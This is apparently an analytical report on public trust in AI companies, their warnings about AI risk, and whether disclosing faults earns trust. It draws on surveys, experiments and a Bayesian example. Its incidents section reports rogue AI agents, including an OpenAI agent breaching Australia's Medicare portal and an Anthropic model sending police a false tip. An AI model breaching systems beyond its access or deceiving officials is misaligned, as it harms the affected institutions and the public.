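Pauer and colleagues suggest that people may rely on trust when they lack control over a hazard, regardless of how much they know about it. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better among people who felt little personal control (−0.13 against −0.10). This finding was exploratory and concerns trust in public authorities. In three earlier studies they cite, on COVID-19, meat and climate change, trust in authorities mattered more when people lacked control, but trust in industry did not. People who feel powerless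 over AI may therefore look to the government for protection without relying any more on OpenAI.

None of these correlations shows that trust lowers perceived risk. People may instead trust the authorities because a hazard seems harmless. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and that the importance of trust varies by hazard and group.

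According to the theory of salient value similarity, people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in a given situation. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* found that the theory fitted Zurich students' answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher then distinguished trust, which they based on shared values, from confidence, which they based on past performance. A patient may have confidence in a surgeon with an excellent record and still not trust her advice on whether to have the operation.

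Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, compared these two kinds of trust in an experiment with 152 London students. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding, mining and taking heroin, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organization. One adviser's figures typically missed the true value by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. In the first 16 rounds, the students saw the right answer after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. They then made 16 more estimates without feedback.

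Each adviser also came with a photograph and a short text about personal values. One had answered five questions exactly as the student had, and the other had given the opposite answers. The questions, such as whether money is more important than most things, had no bearing on anyone's ability to estimate the dangers of hang-gliding.

Students relied more on the more accurate adviser. On a scale where 0.5 means equal reliance, their estimates gave that adviser a weight of 0.61 when it was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organization. But they also relied more on advisers who shared their values, even after seeing both advisers' records. The two effects were separate, so a good record did not cancel out the disadvantage of having different values.

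The students' estimates also favoured the better adviser more than their later ratings of trust did (0.57 and 0.55). A source may influence people more than they admit or realize. If so, a poll in which most people say they distrust AI companies would not show how much the companies' warnings influence them.

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, so developers have almost no track record on the question that matters most. People therefore probably give more weight to whether the speaker seems to be on their side.

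Greater trust in a developer could raise or lower someone's fear of AI. A person who trusts Anthropic to describe the risks accurately will take its warnings more seriously, but a person who trusts it to manage those risks may feel safer. A single survey question about trust in the company doesn't distinguish these two kinds of trust.

### How far a warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a warning should change the beliefs of someone who reasons consistently. The listener needs three numbers: the probability of serious danger before hearing the warning (the prior), the probability that the company would issue a warning if the danger were real, and the probability that it would do so anyway if there were none. If the prior is 20%, the listener's new belief is

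0.20 × *a* / (0.20 × *a* + 0.80 × *b*),

where *a* is the probability of a warning if there is serious danger and *b* is the probability of a warning if there isn't. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose first that warnings work against a company's interests, so it rarely issues one without good reason. It would warn with probability 0.30 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. A warning would then raise the listener's belief in serious danger from 20% to 60%, since 0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60.

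Now suppose that warnings are good marketing, so the company would warn with probability 0.60 if the danger were real and 0.50 if it were not. The calculation becomes 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), and belief in the danger rises only to 23%. The company is more likely to warn of a real danger than in the first case, but its warning is much weaker evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which was 6 in the first case and is 1.2 here.

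| Reading of the company's motives | Warns if danger | Warns if no danger | Belief after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are costly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Warnings are marketing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 23% |
| Two-thirds costly, one-third marketing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |

The last row describes a listener who is unsure about the company's motives and gives the first reading two-thirds weight. For this listener, the chance of a warning is 2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.40 if there is danger and 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.20 if there isn't, so a warning raises their belief in danger to 33%.

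The answer is lower than the weighted average of 60% and 23%, about 48%, because the warning is also evidence about the company. Overall, a company for which warnings are costly would issue one only 10% of the time, while a company that uses them as marketing would do so 52% of the time. After hearing a warning, the listener should therefore lower the probability that warnings are costly for the company from 67% to 28%. Even a fairly modest initial suspicion of marketing thus removes most of the warning's effect on the listener.

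But a suspicious listener should lower their belief in the danger after a warning only if they think the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A consistent listener who considers the warnings pure marketing, equally likely whether or not the danger is real, should stay at 20%.

Several independent warnings can be much stronger evidence than one. Two warnings made against the speakers' own interests would raise belief to 90%, and four would raise it above 99%. But when Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all spoke within a day in September 2026, three of them were responding to the first. They also run competing companies with similar motives, so if marketing explains one statement, it may well explain the others. The three later statements should therefore have counted for much less than the first.

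Real listeners don't carry out these calculations. The students at Yale stopped discounting a message without learning anything new, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow unless they had forgotten the source. But the example shows that two people can start with the same belief, hear the same words and reasonably end up far apart, at 60% and 23%, because they disagree about what the speaker has to gain.

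### Is a developer's warning against its interest?

There is a good case that warnings about AI risk hurt the developers who make them. A bank deciding whether to let AI agents into its systems may hesitate when their developer says that more capable agents could take over the internet. A company that has publicly described a danger will also find it hard to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. Warnings also encourage legislators to pass laws, such as the one Amodei has proposed, that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

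The opposing argument is that warnings advertise the product. A customer who hears that a system might one day overpower humanity may conclude that it can handle a company's accounts. Investors may reason the same way. The existential risks and the enormous valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus both rest on the belief that AI will become extremely powerful.

Regulation can also favour the companies that ask for it, which is what Sacks meant by regulatory capture. Suppose a mandatory audit costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Legislators could reduce this advantage by exempting small companies or covering only the most powerful models.

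Even liability may not give a company a clear reason to avoid warning about risks. A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by showing that it told customers about a risk, and staying silent may cost such a company more than warning them.

Neither reading fits every statement. A warning about AI in general costs the company that makes it little, because any lost sales are spread across the industry while that company alone gets credit for candour. A warning about a distant future costs even less, since it suggests that today's product is safe to buy. The risk to sales is more obvious when a company names a fault in its own model, though that doesn't settle whether the admission makes people trust the company more. Delaying the training of a new model is also costly, if the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

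The behaviour of other companies is some evidence against the view that warnings about AI are purely marketing. If talk of catastrophe were an easy way to sell AI, we would expect Meta and Nvidia to use it too, but Zuckerberg and Huang both objected to the call for a slowdown. Their companies may have less to gain from warnings, since Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and Nvidia sells chips to everyone. Still, their objections suggest that warnings have drawbacks for at least some companies.

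Their reassurances deserve the same scrutiny as the warnings. Suppose Nvidia's Jensen Huang would play down the danger with probability 0.90 if there were none and 0.80 if it were real (these numbers are also invented). A listener who had put the chance of real danger at 20% should then lower it only to about 18%. Huang's opinion would provide almost no evidence, even if it were correct.

Whether a warning surprises its audience may matter more to them than how much it actually harms the speaker's interests. In the river experiment, people judged the lawyer by whether his speech fitted what they knew about him. In 2015 few people expected the founder of an AI company to call the technology a threat to humanity. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said such things so often that anyone who followed them expected it. Those followers could attribute another warning to habit, conviction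 or a wish for publicity, but would find the same warning from Huang much harder to explain away.

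## Whether people trust AI companies and believe their warnings

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but about half think these leaders believe their own warnings about AI's dangers. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 3% of adults trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% not at all. In a Politico poll conducted by Public First that month, about half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings are marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, The Express Tribune reports.

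### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Other surveys also find little trust in AI companies, though the figures depend on what the companies are being trusted to do. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. In a YouGov survey of almost 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in late 2025 and published by Anthropic (2026), 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic has a stake in the subject but had little reason to understate that figure.

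People who don't trust the leaders of AI companies don't always actively distrust them. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May survey in which the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac's question had no middle answer, so its 74% with little or no trust probably includes many people who have never thought much about these leaders. But indifference is unlikely to explain the 45% who chose "none at all".

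Many people also don't know whether AI companies act in their interests. In an April 2025 survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), only 5% of respondents thought the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests, 37% thought they don't, and 54% said they didn't know enough to judge. If people tend to trust those who seem to share their values, most of the public didn't yet know enough about AI developers to decide whether to trust them.

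The distrust dates back to at least August 2023, when 82% of voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). However, someone can think well of a company and still not want it to regulate itself. Pew's question is a better measure of change because Pew has repeated it. The share with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both August 2024 and February 2026.

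The average is stable, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The share with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. As with the parties' reversal on concern about AI, the change of president is a more likely explanation than anything the companies said about risk.

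### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

Roughly a quarter of adults, at least, think AI leaders' warnings are sincere but have little or no trust in the leaders. This estimate assumes that everyone who told Quinnipiac they trust the leaders (24%) also considers the warnings sincere. Even then, they would be only about half of the people who consider the warnings sincere. The estimate combines two separate polls, so it could be off by several points.

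Quinnipiac's September poll shows that distrust of AI leaders doesn't stop people from fearing AI. Of those polled, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views.

This is consistent, since people asked whether they trust AI leaders may also think about how those leaders handle personal data, whether they care about workers, or whether they would delay a profitable product that seemed unsafe.

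Believing that a warning is sincere can be a reason to distrust the speaker. Two days before Amodei's September essay, Axios wrote that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". If Altman is only marketing, there may be no danger, but if he is a hypocrite, he believes in the danger and builds the technology anyway, which gives a listener reason to fear both him and AI.

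The Anthropic researcher who resigned that month took roughly the second view. He condemned the company's conduct but said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

Some members of the public reason similarly about Musk. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open-ended questions from 1,087 adults in March and April. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings made an impression on many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risks, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. Others thought his intelligence and track record made him better suited than most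 to manage them.

Respondents to the Politico poll could think AI leaders sincere but mistaken, so Landymore goes too far in concluding from it that the public is "by and large" buying what the leaders say. People can also worry about AI without finding the leaders sincere. In the same poll, half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, but 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so more than a tenth must have seen such a risk without saying that the leaders were sincere.

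The timing probably helped the leaders too, since people who had just seen rivals back Amodei's call for a slowdown may have been unusually willing to believe the warnings were genuine. Nobody knows whether that impression lasted.

Some of the 26% who called the warnings marketing may have meant marketing to investors rather than customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money but frightens consumers.

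Some people also suspect AI companies of understating risks. In the Morning Consult survey, 33% said AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and only 13% said the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks. Someone could easily think that developers talk too much about extinction and too little about fake videos or stolen data, and might see another warning about extinction as a way of changing the subject.

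### Suspicion of the rules that companies propose

People judge AI companies' policy proposals more harshly than their warnings. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June, about the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry.

| What the proposals are designed to do | All adults | Those with an opinion |
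|---|---|---|
| Primarily benefit the companies | 43.3% | 64% |
| Serve the public and the companies equally | 14.8% | 22% |
| Primarily protect the public | 9.1% | 14% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 32.8% | – |

The question gave a reason with each of these answers. One was that the proposals benefit the companies by shaping the rules to favour established firms, and the other was that they protect the public because the companies are genuinely trying to prevent harm. Some respondents may have first met the argument about regulatory capture in the question and found it convincing. The 43% therefore shows how many people accept this suspicion when they read it, and perhaps fewer would have raised it themselves.

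Far more people thought in September that the warnings were sincere than thought in June that the companies' proposals mainly protect the public (9.1%). Even if everyone in that 9.1% also considered the warnings sincere, about four in ten adults would consider them sincere without thinking that the proposals mainly protect the public. Many of these people may be unsure about the proposals, though, so the two polls don't prove that anyone thinks the warnings are sincere but the proposals are self-serving.

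People can reasonably believe that an AI executive is afraid of the technology and still question why he favors a particular law. Mandatory audits, unlimited liability for damage and a ban on the largest models might all reduce the danger from rogue AI agents. If his company already pays for audits, a law requiring them would cost it little and burden smaller rivals, while the ban could ruin it. He might campaign for audits and sincerely believe he was acting out of fear.

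Experts voiced the same suspicion in October 2023, when Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 216 computer science professors at 67 of the top 100 American programmes. Axios' *Expert survey* reports that 56% considered AI executives "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Tech executives had recently met senators behind closed doors to discuss rules for their industry.

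The professors were asked about executives' calls for regulation, not their warnings, so they may have thought the executives' fears were real. Of those surveyed, 72% were also at least somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up. They could judge technical claims better than most people, but knowing how neural networks work gives them no special insight into executives' motives. Axios cautioned that the professors' views might reflect their knowledge of technology more than expertise in politics.

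### Companies, governments and independent experts

Americans don't trust the government much more than AI companies, and on some questions they trust it less. Higher figures in the table below always mean more trust.

| Survey and question | AI companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: trusted to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% |
| Verasight: should have the final say in a safety dispute | 16% | 49% |
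| Verasight: trusted more to judge whether a model is safe | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% |
| Pew: at least some confidence in how they handle AI | 33% | 25% |
| Morning Consult: net trust to use AI responsibly | −14 | −28 |

(Net trust is the share who trust an institution minus the share who don't.)

The government rates higher than AI companies when polls ask who should decide, but lower when they ask how well each will do its own job, which for the government, in Pew's question, means regulating AI effectively. People can want government oversight without expecting the government to do it well. Most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News, but a company judging its own product has a conflict of interest that a government agency usually lacks.

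Survey answers about "the government" also depend on who is in charge. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. A preference for government over companies in one year may therefore change after the next election.

In Anthropic's survey, 43% of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 15% who trusted AI companies. Trust in international bodies (20%) and in state and local governments (19%) was close to trust in the federal government.

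That large lead may partly come from the words "independent" and "experts" in the label, which imply that these people have no stake in the outcome and know the subject. A real organization would have to persuade people of both. For instance, the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will depend on the companies for access, so someone who distrusts the companies may not consider them independent. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, but that doesn't show they would believe the results.

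None of these surveys asked whose warning about AI people would find most convincing. It is reasonable to guess that they would believe a university scientist more readily than a chief executive, because the scientist has less to gain. But trusting experts to make decisions is different from believing their predictions, and the 43% is still less than half of the public.

### Whether people tell the companies apart

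Many people have no opinion of individual AI companies. When Slingshot Strategies asked respondents whether they had strong feelings about any of six named companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

In brand surveys from March and April 2026, Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
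|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

More people trusted than distrusted each of the five brands, although the same pollster found that AI companies as a group had a net trust of −14. People may judge a brand by a product they find useful, but judge "AI companies" by what they read in the news. Or people who dislike the industry may have no opinion of its less familiar brands.

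How the companies rank on trust also depends on whether people with no opinion are counted. Among all adults, almost twice as many trusted OpenAI as trusted Anthropic, but among adults with an opinion, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI.

This may explain why two other polls seem to disagree about whether people trust the most outspoken developers more. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations published in May (Axios, 2026). Respondents rated only companies they said they were familiar with, and about 325 people rated each company (Axios, 2026). Few Americans knew Anthropic well when the survey ran in February and March. Pew found in February that 6% used its chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. The people who rated Anthropic were therefore probably more likely than most Americans to be its customers or to follow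 the industry.

A CNBC/Generation Lab poll of 1,088 young people, published in August, found that majorities distrusted all nine of the industry leaders it covered (Lahiri, 2026, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*). Nadella of Microsoft did best, but 65% still distrusted him. According to TechSpot, 30% trusted Musk, 29% Zuckerberg, 26% Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and 24% Amodei. Only Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company that works with the military, ranked lower. The shares who trusted and distrusted Karp add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they had no opinion. Those who had never heard of Amodei may well have answered that they didn't trust him.

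Trust in AI leaders and their companies has no obvious relationship to how outspoken the leaders are about risk. Nadella, who isn't known for warning of catastrophe, ranked first for trust, and Altman, who is, ranked second. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet net trust in his company xAI fell by 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest fall among the ten brands Morning Consult compared. Its chatbot, Grok, had meanwhile produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, many without their consent, which is a much simpler explanation for the fall than Musk's statements about extinction. Over the same period, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 points for Gemini, and fell by 2.2 points for OpenAI.

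Some AI companies also have reputations from their older products. In the 2024 Harris ranking, OpenAI scored 71.8, Meta 59.6 and X, Musk's social network, 58.8, according to Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024). Meta had been working on AI for years, but people knew it mainly for Facebook and Instagram and the privacy scandals around them. That history would make a frank statement about AI risk from Zuckerberg harder to believe. Google and Microsoft may benefit from people's long experience with their search engine and office software.

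Even if the companies most outspoken about risk were clearly the most trusted, this wouldn't show that their openness builds trust. There are only a few companies to compare, and they also differ in their products, politics and past conduct. Trust could also come first, since people who already like a company may read its warnings more charitably or be the only ones who notice them.

Anthropic's high Harris ranking may reflect admiration for its dispute with the US military rather than for Amodei's essays. Early in 2026, the company refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI. Respondents to the Slingshot survey praised the refusal across party lines, and one said Anthropic should get a medal. Anthropic first entered the Harris ranking in 2026 (The Washington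 Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score that might help separate the two explanations.

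## Whether admitting risk makes a company more trusted

When a developer admits a fault in its product, people may see the company as more honest but the product as less safe. Developers who hope that candour earns trust are assuming that people will notice the honesty and give it more weight than the bad news. Most of the evidence on this comes from mock trials, consumer companies and nuclear power, and only a little from AI.

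### Revealing bad news before someone else does

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own side before their opponents can, which researchers call "stealing thunder". *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this tactic on students acting as jurors. In an assault case, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of the trial. In one, the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up; in another, the prosecutor raised it; in the third, the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor did. Another 148 students heard a negligence case with damaging evidence about the plaintiff's main witness, who revealed it himself in one version.

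In both trials, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it. The researchers' analysis suggested that revealing it made that side seem more credible, which then affected the verdicts. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, by Dolnik, Case and Williams, found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer didn't play down the evidence.

The best estimate here of the effect's size comes from Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. They pooled six of their own experiments, including ones that had not worked well individually, with 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students. The students read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient, and learned of the misconduct either from the man himself or from someone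 else.

The confession made him seem slightly more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.13), credible (0.09) and expert (0.08). In the main experiment, which had 201 participants, the politician's average trustworthiness rating on a nine-point scale was 3.76 if a committee exposed him and 4.75 if he confessed, which was still below the midpoint.

He did better if he also explained why he was confessing (5.63) or how he had discovered the problem (5.73). Across the six experiments, such explanations made him seem more trustworthy and credible but not more expert, apparently because people took them as evidence of his character and learned little about his competence. An AI company that explains how it caught a misbehaving agent might likewise seem more honest but no better at building agents.

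### When silence looks better

These experiments compare a confession with exposure by someone else, but a company deciding whether to admit a fault can also hope that nobody finds out. Let *H* be people's trust in the company if the fault stays hidden, *S* their trust if the company discloses it, and *O* their trust if an outsider does. If *p* is the chance that an outsider will reveal a fault the company hides, then disclosure produces more trust on average when

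*p* > (*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *O*).

Suppose the politician would have scored 6 (an invented figure) if nobody had heard about the donation. With the ratings above, confessing without explaining why gives him a higher expected rating than staying silent only if the chance of exposure is more than (6 − 4.75)/(6 − 3.76), or about 56%. If he explains why he is confessing, the threshold falls to 17%.

A developer often has a good chance of hiding a fault, because many incidents happen inside its systems, where only its staff can see them. It also has to consider legal risk, not just trust. *How to tell the crisis* notes that lawyers and crisis teams often disagree about quick disclosure, since a spokesperson's words can have legal consequences.

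Audiences may consider whether an admission could have been avoided. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova and colleagues in which people who confessed seemed more credible when nobody else was likely to have discovered what they had done. An AI developer would therefore probably gain the most credibility by admitting risks that outsiders are unlikely to discover, which are also the risks it has the least reason to admit.

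### Companies in a crisis

Stealing thunder can work for companies too, though perhaps not for all of them. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments comparing companies that disclosed bad news themselves with companies whose bad news came from a third party. Self-disclosure made consumers trust a company more and choose its products more often if it already had a poor reputation, but made no difference if it had a good one.

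*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that people trusted companies with a good reputation more than companies with a bad one after both had disclosed a crisis. We would expect people to trust the better-liked company more in any case, so this result doesn't show which company gained more trust by disclosing.

If Fennis and Stroebe's result carries over to AI, developers stand to gain from admitting risks, because most Americans have little trust in AI companies' leaders. People expect a disreputable company to hide its faults, so an admission may surprise them.

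The Dutch experiment also found that stealing thunder worked better than waiting for exposure when a product had caused harm, but not when the company had behaved immorally. AI incidents can be hard to classify this way. An agent that breaks into another company's computers looks like a faulty product, but if executives had ignored warnings about it, the public may see a moral failure.

Stealing thunder depends on people not noticing that the company is trying to persuade them. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it was effective when participants were not explicitly aware of this aim. About a quarter of Americans call AI leaders' warnings marketing, so many of them may suspect an admission too. Careful thought can also remove the benefit. When mock jurors had the chance to think a case through, the defendant no longer gained from revealing the damaging evidence first.

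Culture may also matter. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs are too few to show where it works less well.

### Stating the case against oneself

Developers also make general arguments that include opposing points, as when Amodei promotes AI and describes how it could go wrong. Researchers call this a two-sided message. Such a message is refutational if it answers the objections it raises and nonrefutational if it only mentions them. For example, a developer sends a refutational message when it says its agents might escape control and explains how it will prevent this.

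The two kinds of message have opposite effects on persuasion. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarizes his earlier meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies. Compared with one-sided messages, refutational messages were more persuasive (average correlation 0.08, 42 studies) and nonrefutational messages were less persuasive (−0.05, 65 studies). A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54% of an audience and 46%.

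In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 107 results across all types of two-sided message, with 20,111 participants, and found an average effect of almost zero (−0.002). They calculated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273. A company therefore can't count on a two-sided message to help, even if the average effect for that type of message is positive.

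The 1999 meta-analysis is more useful for judging trust because O'Keefe analyzed credibility separately from persuasion, and advertising separately from other topics.

| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the objections, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Only mentions the objections, not advertising | No clear difference | Lower |
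| Answers the objections, advertising (few studies) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Only mentions the objections, advertising | Higher | No clear difference |

An advertiser who admits a weakness and says nothing more about it seems more credible but sells no more than before. *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* describes a similar split, in which people find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to view the message itself less favourably.

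People disagree about whether a developer's risk statement counts as advertising. Those who read it as a contribution to public debate may find the company less persuasive if it offers no answer to the danger it describes, while those who read it as an advertisement might be impressed that the company mentioned a danger at all.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to win

The bad news in an admission of risk may lower trust in a company more than any appearance of honesty raises it. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He described a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a large nuclear power plant in their community. For each item, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

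Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. Half of the students rated the effect 6 or 7 when the county medical examiner reported that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, but only 18% did when the examiner reported that they were healthier than average. The only good news that had a substantial effect was the creation of a local advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

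Slovic attributed this partly to bad events being more visible and carrying more weight in people's minds. But people can react this way without any bias, because good news about safety often contains little information. Suppose a well-run plant has a 99% chance of getting through a year without an accident, and a badly run one has a 90% chance. Someone who thinks a plant is equally likely to be either should put the chance that it is well run at 52% after an accident-free year, but at 9% after a year with an accident. After the accident, it would take 25 accident-free years for that person to get back to 50%.

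The students were also predicting how they would react to events that had not happened. Real reactions depend a good deal on what people already believe. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) showed 396 people in Britain similar news items about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but people who already favoured the technology interpreted the events differently from those who opposed it or were undecided.

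When Anthropic publishes a fault in one of its models, people who trust the company can take this as proof of its openness, while people who don't can take it as proof that its models are dangerous. Both groups may become more confident in their original opinion. This seems to conflict with Fennis and Stroebe's finding that distrusted companies gain most from disclosure. Both can be true if disclosing a fault lowers trust in a distrusted company, but far less than if someone else had exposed it.

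### An experiment on AI companies in Singapore

The most direct evidence on AI companies comes from *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025). In February 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Singapore to grade how much they trusted companies, each described in five short statements. Each statement covered one quality at one of three levels, so there were 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27, a total of 16,200 grades across all participants.

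The table shows how much each level added to the average grade, compared with the lowest level of the same quality.

| Quality | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its AI works | Selective explanation: +0.87 | Full explanation: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | No vision of benefits to society, ignores customers' feedback | Has the vision, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Has the vision, uses feedback: +1.52 |
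| Standards | Follows its own | Follows national ones: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.43 | A little, designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also in some complex ones: +0.12 | Also in many complex ones: +0.14 |

A company at the lowest level of every quality got a grade of about 2.9. Full transparency alone would raise the grade to 4.7, and the best level of every quality would raise it to about 7.4, so transparency accounts for about 40% of the possible gain. Transparency raised the grade slightly more when the company also used customers' feedback. When participants later chose between pairs of companies, each with one outstanding quality, they picked the fully transparent one 72% of the time.

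The experiment supports the idea that openness earns trust, but it didn't test openness about risk. The "full explanations" mentioned no fault, limit or danger, so participants never had to weigh candour against bad news. They also didn't see the explanations. Prissé and colleagues infer that explaining the technology publicly gives people confidence whether or not they understand it. This is plausible, but participants may simply have rewarded the more attractive-sounding description. They graded 40 companies using only five facts about each, so they probably gave each fact more attention than they would in a newspaper.

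The results also don't show that people care little about safety. "Reliability" here meant the range of environments in which the technology works, and a system can work in many environments and be dangerous in all of them. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age of 32, and came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments. Americans in late 2026, after months of news about rogue agents, might weigh the five qualities differently.

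### Published incidents

Developers' later admissions have contained much more bad news. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures look like stealing thunder, since OpenAI announced the faults itself. But it published many of the cases several months after they happened, and people learning of them for the first time may ask why it took so long.

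An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

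Both complaints came from officials whose own systems were involved, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The complaints are consistent with Slovic's result if people treat a late disclosure as a cover-up, but we don't know whether people do. Even with polls from just before and after publication, it would be hard to tell how much of any change in trust in OpenAI came from the incidents and how much from the September call for a slowdown.

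In an online survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August, 55% said that slowing AI development would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily AI users, according to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. The sample was not random, and people are often wrong about what would change their minds. The question was also about trust in the models rather than in the companies. Someone could expect slower development to produce safer models and still think that the companies had agreed to it for selfish reasons.

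Publishing incidents can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year, notices half of them, and publishes all of those. Another has 100, notices half, and publishes a tenth of those. The public hears of 20 incidents at the safer company and 5 at the more dangerous one. Unless people know how hard each company looks for incidents and what share it publishes, they can infer almost nothing about safety from the totals, and a company that publishes more may lose trust.

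### Evaluators inside the companies

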